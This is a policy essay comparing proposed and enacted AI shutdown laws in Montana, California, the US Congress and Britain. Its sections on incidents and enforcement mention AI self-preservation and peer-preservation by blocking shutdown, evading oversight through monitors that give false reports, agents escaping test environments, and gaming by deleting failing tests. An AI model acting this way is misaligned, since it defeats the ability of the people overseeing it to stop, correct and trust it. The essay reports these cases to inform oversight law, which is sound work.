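The bill that became Montana's Right to Compute Act originally contained the most direct rule on AI-controlled infrastructure. It would have required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators later removed this requirement. Security agencies recommend much the same safeguard for industrial equipment.

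The version that became law in 2025 requires only a reasonable risk-management policy that takes recognised standards into account. The operator can write this policy after the AI is in charge. The Act doesn't require a way to return to manual control, though a careful operator would include one.

The rest of the Act makes shutdown orders harder to justify. It protects people's right to own and use computers for lawful purposes, and lets the state restrict that right only when necessary and in a way narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. An order to stop an AI in the middle of an attack would probably pass this test. A precautionary order based on a 2 per cent chance of disaster might not, even if the expected harm would justify it. The Act binds only Montana's state and local governments, so it would not block a federal order.

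### California's change of mind

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which covered training as well as use.

An early draft defined a full shutdown to include every copy on any computer in a person's possession. Supporters of open models objected that developers can't recall weights they have published. Legislators then narrowed the duty to models the developer still controls, which was fair to developers but left published models without an off-switch.

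SB 1047 would also have required companies that run large computing clusters to be able to shut down any machines a customer was using to train or run models. This would have helped with the hypothetical agent on leased machines, which its developer could not stop. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill did not let any official order a shutdown directly, so the state's attorney general would have had to go to court to seek one.

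Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a rule based on cost and size could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous, and give the public a false sense of security. A law he signed a year later contains no shutdown requirement, but it does require developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

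Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch after AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend, among other things, how California could require one. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, describes the order as a reversal of Newsom's position on parts of the bill he had vetoed.

The agencies' report came out on 18 November. The main proposal, as summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state would use this power when a company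 refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut them down, and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

The demonstration is probably more useful than the power to give orders. In July, OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing, and in September its automatic stop failed. It didn't refuse to stop them in either case. An order from California would not have solved either problem, but a realistic drill might have exposed the faulty stop beforehand. A state order would matter more if a company understood the danger but kept the model running to protect its revenue.

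Independent verification would also let California check whether people can operate the switch without going through an AI. The governor's summary includes no such requirement, so legislators or the verifiers would have to add one.

These are recommendations, and legislators cannot propose a bill based on them until they return on 7 December. The next governor will probably decide whether to sign one. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he wants "real shutdown authority" in law, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

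### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced a federal bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Lieu cited the breach as a reason for the bill, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). But the published text is dated 13 July, so its drafters could not have known about the breach or designed the bill to address it.

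The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product that includes one.
- It makes that technology available to others, for example as an online service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

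Personal, academic and non-commercial use would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would update the definitions every year. The Secretary could therefore extend them to smaller models if those became dangerous, which partly answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

Each company would need the technical ability to do four things:

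1. Stop the model from producing output.
2. End users' access to it.
3. Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk.
4. Shut the technology down.

The bill doesn't define "shut down", whereas SB 1047 explicitly included training. The omission could matter because the September incident at OpenAI happened during a training run. It's also unclear whether the duty would apply to a model that a company kept for its own use, because the definition of a covered company depends on offering the technology to others. Homeland Security could settle both questions in its rules.

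The Secretary would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of responses, including slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The last of these is close to the safe-fallback proposal, but the Secretary would not have to require it, so a company might never have to prepare a backup. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

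The bill does not require a person to operate the switch. A company could meet the duty by having an AI monitor decide when to stop a model and having software carry out the decision. It could also let an AI manage the only control page. The bill places no duty on a power company or hospital that only uses a covered model, so neither would have to be able to run without the model.

### What would count as an incident

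Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered AI
- unintended conduct by the AI that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- an AI hiding its own abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

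The bill's clause on interference applies no matter who interferes, so it would cover an employee who ignored the order, an AI that blocked its own shutdown, or an AI that blocked another AI's shutdown. Few other legal texts would cover that last case, called peer-preservation, though the bill's drafters may not have had it in mind.

Applying the definitions to events and experiments like those of 2025 and 2026 gives mixed results.

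| Event | Would it be a covered incident? |
| --- | --- |
| An AI agent in ordinary use blocks the shutdown of another company's covered model | Yes |
| An AI monitor gives a false report to protect another model | Unclear. The clause on hiding covers only what an AI hides about itself, but subverting a monitor can count as loss of control |
| Agents under test escape and attack another company | Unclear. The bill exempts structured testing, though these agents had left the test environment |
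| Researchers report a way past a model's safeguards | Probably not, if they found it through testing and nobody has been harmed |
| A model refuses a shutdown in a laboratory experiment | No, because of the exemption for testing |

The Hugging Face breach, which helped to publicise the bill, is therefore a borderline case under it. The exemption has a good purpose because companies would stop looking for dangerous behaviour if every failed test could bring a federal order. It covers red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, only in a controlled environment. The bill sets no such limit on "other structured testing", and adding one would remove most of the doubt.

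The bill would probably not cover the June withdrawal of the two Claude models. Officials acted because of what people might do with a model, before any incident had occurred. To do so again, they would still need export controls or some other law.

The loss-of-control clause, by contrast, is too broad. A programming agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. Such behaviour is common, and companies would have to report each covered incident within 15 days. Limiting the clause to serious behaviour would keep the reports useful and narrow the grounds for an order.

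### From the order to the appeal

Before ordering a company to act, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. The action would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry out the following duties "as soon as practicable":

- keep the weights and records of what the system did
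- tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them, as far as practicable
- confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order

The bill would then require Homeland Security to verify this through an audit, the system's data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. If AI produces the system's data, an on-site inspection would be the best check, because inspectors could look at the machines themselves.

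A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If no answer came, the request would fail. The order would stay in force throughout, so a company that used the full 48 hours could be offline for a week before it got a decision. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill sets no expiration date for an order.

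Fines under the bill could reach $2 million a day for general violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that just met the revenue threshold, earning about $1.4 million a day from its AI, the larger fine would be about 15 times that income. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, the same fine would be about 15 per cent of daily income. If an order stopped everything that company sold, paying the fine could cost less than obeying. A court order, which the attorney general could seek under the bill, is a stronger threat to a company of that size.

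POLITICO reports that the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, two groups that favour safety rules, support the AI Kill Switch Act. It also reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had proposed a very different plan less than two months earlier. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress hasn't passed it by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

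### Why Britain's government said no

In Britain, the debate concerns the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules that protect essential services from cyberattacks. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres and dangerous AI systems in a national security emergency. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that he called the powers a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could compromise national infrastructure.

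The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, gives the reason that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same model remained available elsewhere or somebody developed a similar one abroad.

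Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has often warned about advanced AI, found the British parliament's rejection of an AI off-switch understandable. He thinks a switch held by one country would be largely ineffective unless AI companies and everyone who runs the infrastructure cooperated, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

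The argument is convincing for a model that runs in American data centres, because an escaped agent could still attack British companies from abroad even if Britain blocked access to the model. The argument is weaker for a model running in a British data centre, because the government could stop those machines whatever happened elsewhere. If they held stolen passwords or controlled something important, a shutdown would help even if copies remained abroad, so the power can be worth having even if it covers only some emergencies.

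### Disconnecting the AI from the infrastructure

While the British government opposed a general kill switch, it proposed a narrower power that could serve some of the same purposes. In the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra proposed "vendor-related directions". A minister could give one to an organisation that carries out an activity essential to the economy or daily life, or that supplies goods or services needed for such an activity. The minister giving the direction would have to believe that the organisation's use of another company's product could endanger national security, and that the direction was necessary and proportionate.

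The direction could ban the organisation from using the product, or require it to remove, disable or modify the product, even if the vendor was outside Britain. The proposal doesn't mention AI, but its wording, "goods, services or facilities", is broad enough to include it.

Suppose a water company uses an American AI to run its pumps, and ministers learn that the model has begun to ignore instructions. They can't order the American company to shut it down, but they could order the water company to disconnect it. The AI would keep running in its data centre but could no longer control the pumps. For a country that depends on foreign AI, the power to order a disconnection is more realistic than a general off-switch, and it applies directly to AI that runs infrastructure.

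The water company would still have to run the pumps some other way. A minister could prepare for this by directing the company to keep and practise manual control, because directions may also require an organisation to reduce risks to an essential service. The power is better suited to preparation than to sudden emergencies, because ministers would first have to name the organisations it covers in regulations, which both Houses of Parliament would normally have to approve. Ministers would also have to give each organisation a reasonable time to comply.

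In October the government added another proposal on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much broader power, under which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and punish those that refused. She objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine such a large power. Neither account describes it as a power to switch a model off.

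The bill is nearly through Parliament. The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords will take it up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would also require data-centre operators and other providers to report significant incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. This would help officials notice trouble, but a report after 24 hours may be too slow if an agent is spreading.

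### Could a government abuse the power?

Critics of these proposals worry about the people who would control the switch as well as about the AI. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified.

A government could use a shutdown order to punish a company it disliked, or to silence a service people were using to criticise it. This is a realistic concern. The Trump administration was already in a public dispute with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models in June 2026. It had a security reason, but outsiders could not tell how much the dispute had influenced the decision.

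Americans had a similar argument about the internet in 2010, when senators proposed emergency powers over critical computer networks and opponents called the bill an "internet kill switch". Egypt's government then cut off nearly all internet access for about five days during the protests of early 2011. The bill's sponsors added a clause that ruled out shutting down the internet, but the bill still failed. Lawmakers who want an AI off-switch will need to persuade people that governments can't abuse it in a similar way.

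The AI Kill Switch Act provides some protection against abuse by limiting orders to defined incidents, requiring a report to Congress and allowing judges to review the orders. But the Secretary both decides whether an incident has occurred and hears the company's first appeal. The Act also defines loss of control so broadly that a determined Secretary could find an incident at almost any large AI company.

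An expiry date would add protection without slowing the first response. In urgent cases, British ministers could name the organisations they can direct without the usual vote, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. Congress could likewise let a shutdown order take effect at once and expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it. Clement-Jones has also proposed adding to the British bill a right to appeal certain enforcement decisions and fines to an independent tribunal, which could reconsider them on their merits.

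### Damage to people who rely on the AI

A legal shutdown can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have to tell its users about an order as soon as practicable, but might not reach them before the service stopped. A hospital that used the model to schedule operations might learn of the order when its software failed. The Secretary would have to weigh such harm quickly, probably without a list of hospitals and power companies that depended on the model, because the bill doesn't require anyone to keep one.

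Supporters can reply that an order need not stop everything. The Secretary could, for example, have one account suspended and leave the hospital connected. That works when the danger comes from a particular user. If the fault is in the model itself, the hospital may face the same danger as everyone else, and leaving it connected could be a mistake. Only a backup would then protect the hospital from both the AI and the shutdown, which is a good reason to require critical users to have one.

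### A company, an official, a judge or an AI?

Developers can usually act fastest, because they understand the system and control the machines. But they lose money when they shut it down, and may not want to admit that something has gone wrong. Officials have less to lose, but they depend on the developer for most of their information. Judges are the most independent and usually the slowest.

These strengths suggest splitting the decision into stages. The developer would have to stop a dangerous system immediately, an official could order the shutdown if the developer didn't act, and a judge would decide whether a long shutdown should continue. California's recommendations and the AI Kill Switch Act both include the first two stages, but neither requires a judge's approval for a long shutdown.

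The law could let an AI stop a system in the first stage but bar it from cancelling or delaying a person's order, or restarting what a person has stopped. This would take only a short clause, but none of the American proposals contains one. The AI Kill Switch Act would treat interference with a lawful order as an incident only after it had happened, whereas a design rule would require companies to prevent it.

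Governments could also issue conflicting orders. Suppose California ordered a company to shut down a model that a federal agency was using in an emergency, and the agency told the company to keep it running. The company would need a quick ruling on which order to follow. Federal law generally overrides state law when the two conflict, but the company might spend days in court establishing whether they do. A federal shutdown law could prevent this delay by stating whether states may still issue their own orders.

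### When the off-switch is in another country

In June, an order from American officials took a model offline worldwide, and foreign governments have noticed. POLITICO cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats in July to push back against talk of a US "kill switch" on American technology, and a law with that name would make their job harder.

People in other countries may see an American off-switch as a way to withdraw essential services during a trade dispute. Smith points out that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models and depends on access to American and Chinese ones. She fears that more regulation would reduce that access. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Those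 figures concern the release of new models under existing rules, so they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to a shutdown power that a government rarely used.

Foreign governments can't fully solve this problem by passing their own shutdown laws, because a model they ban could still affect their citizens from abroad. An agreement between governments would do more. The United States could promise to warn its allies before stopping a model that their hospitals or power companies use, and the allies could promise to stop any copies in their own data centres. This would make a shutdown less damaging and more likely to work, but it would still depend on countries such as China agreeing to stop models their own companies run.
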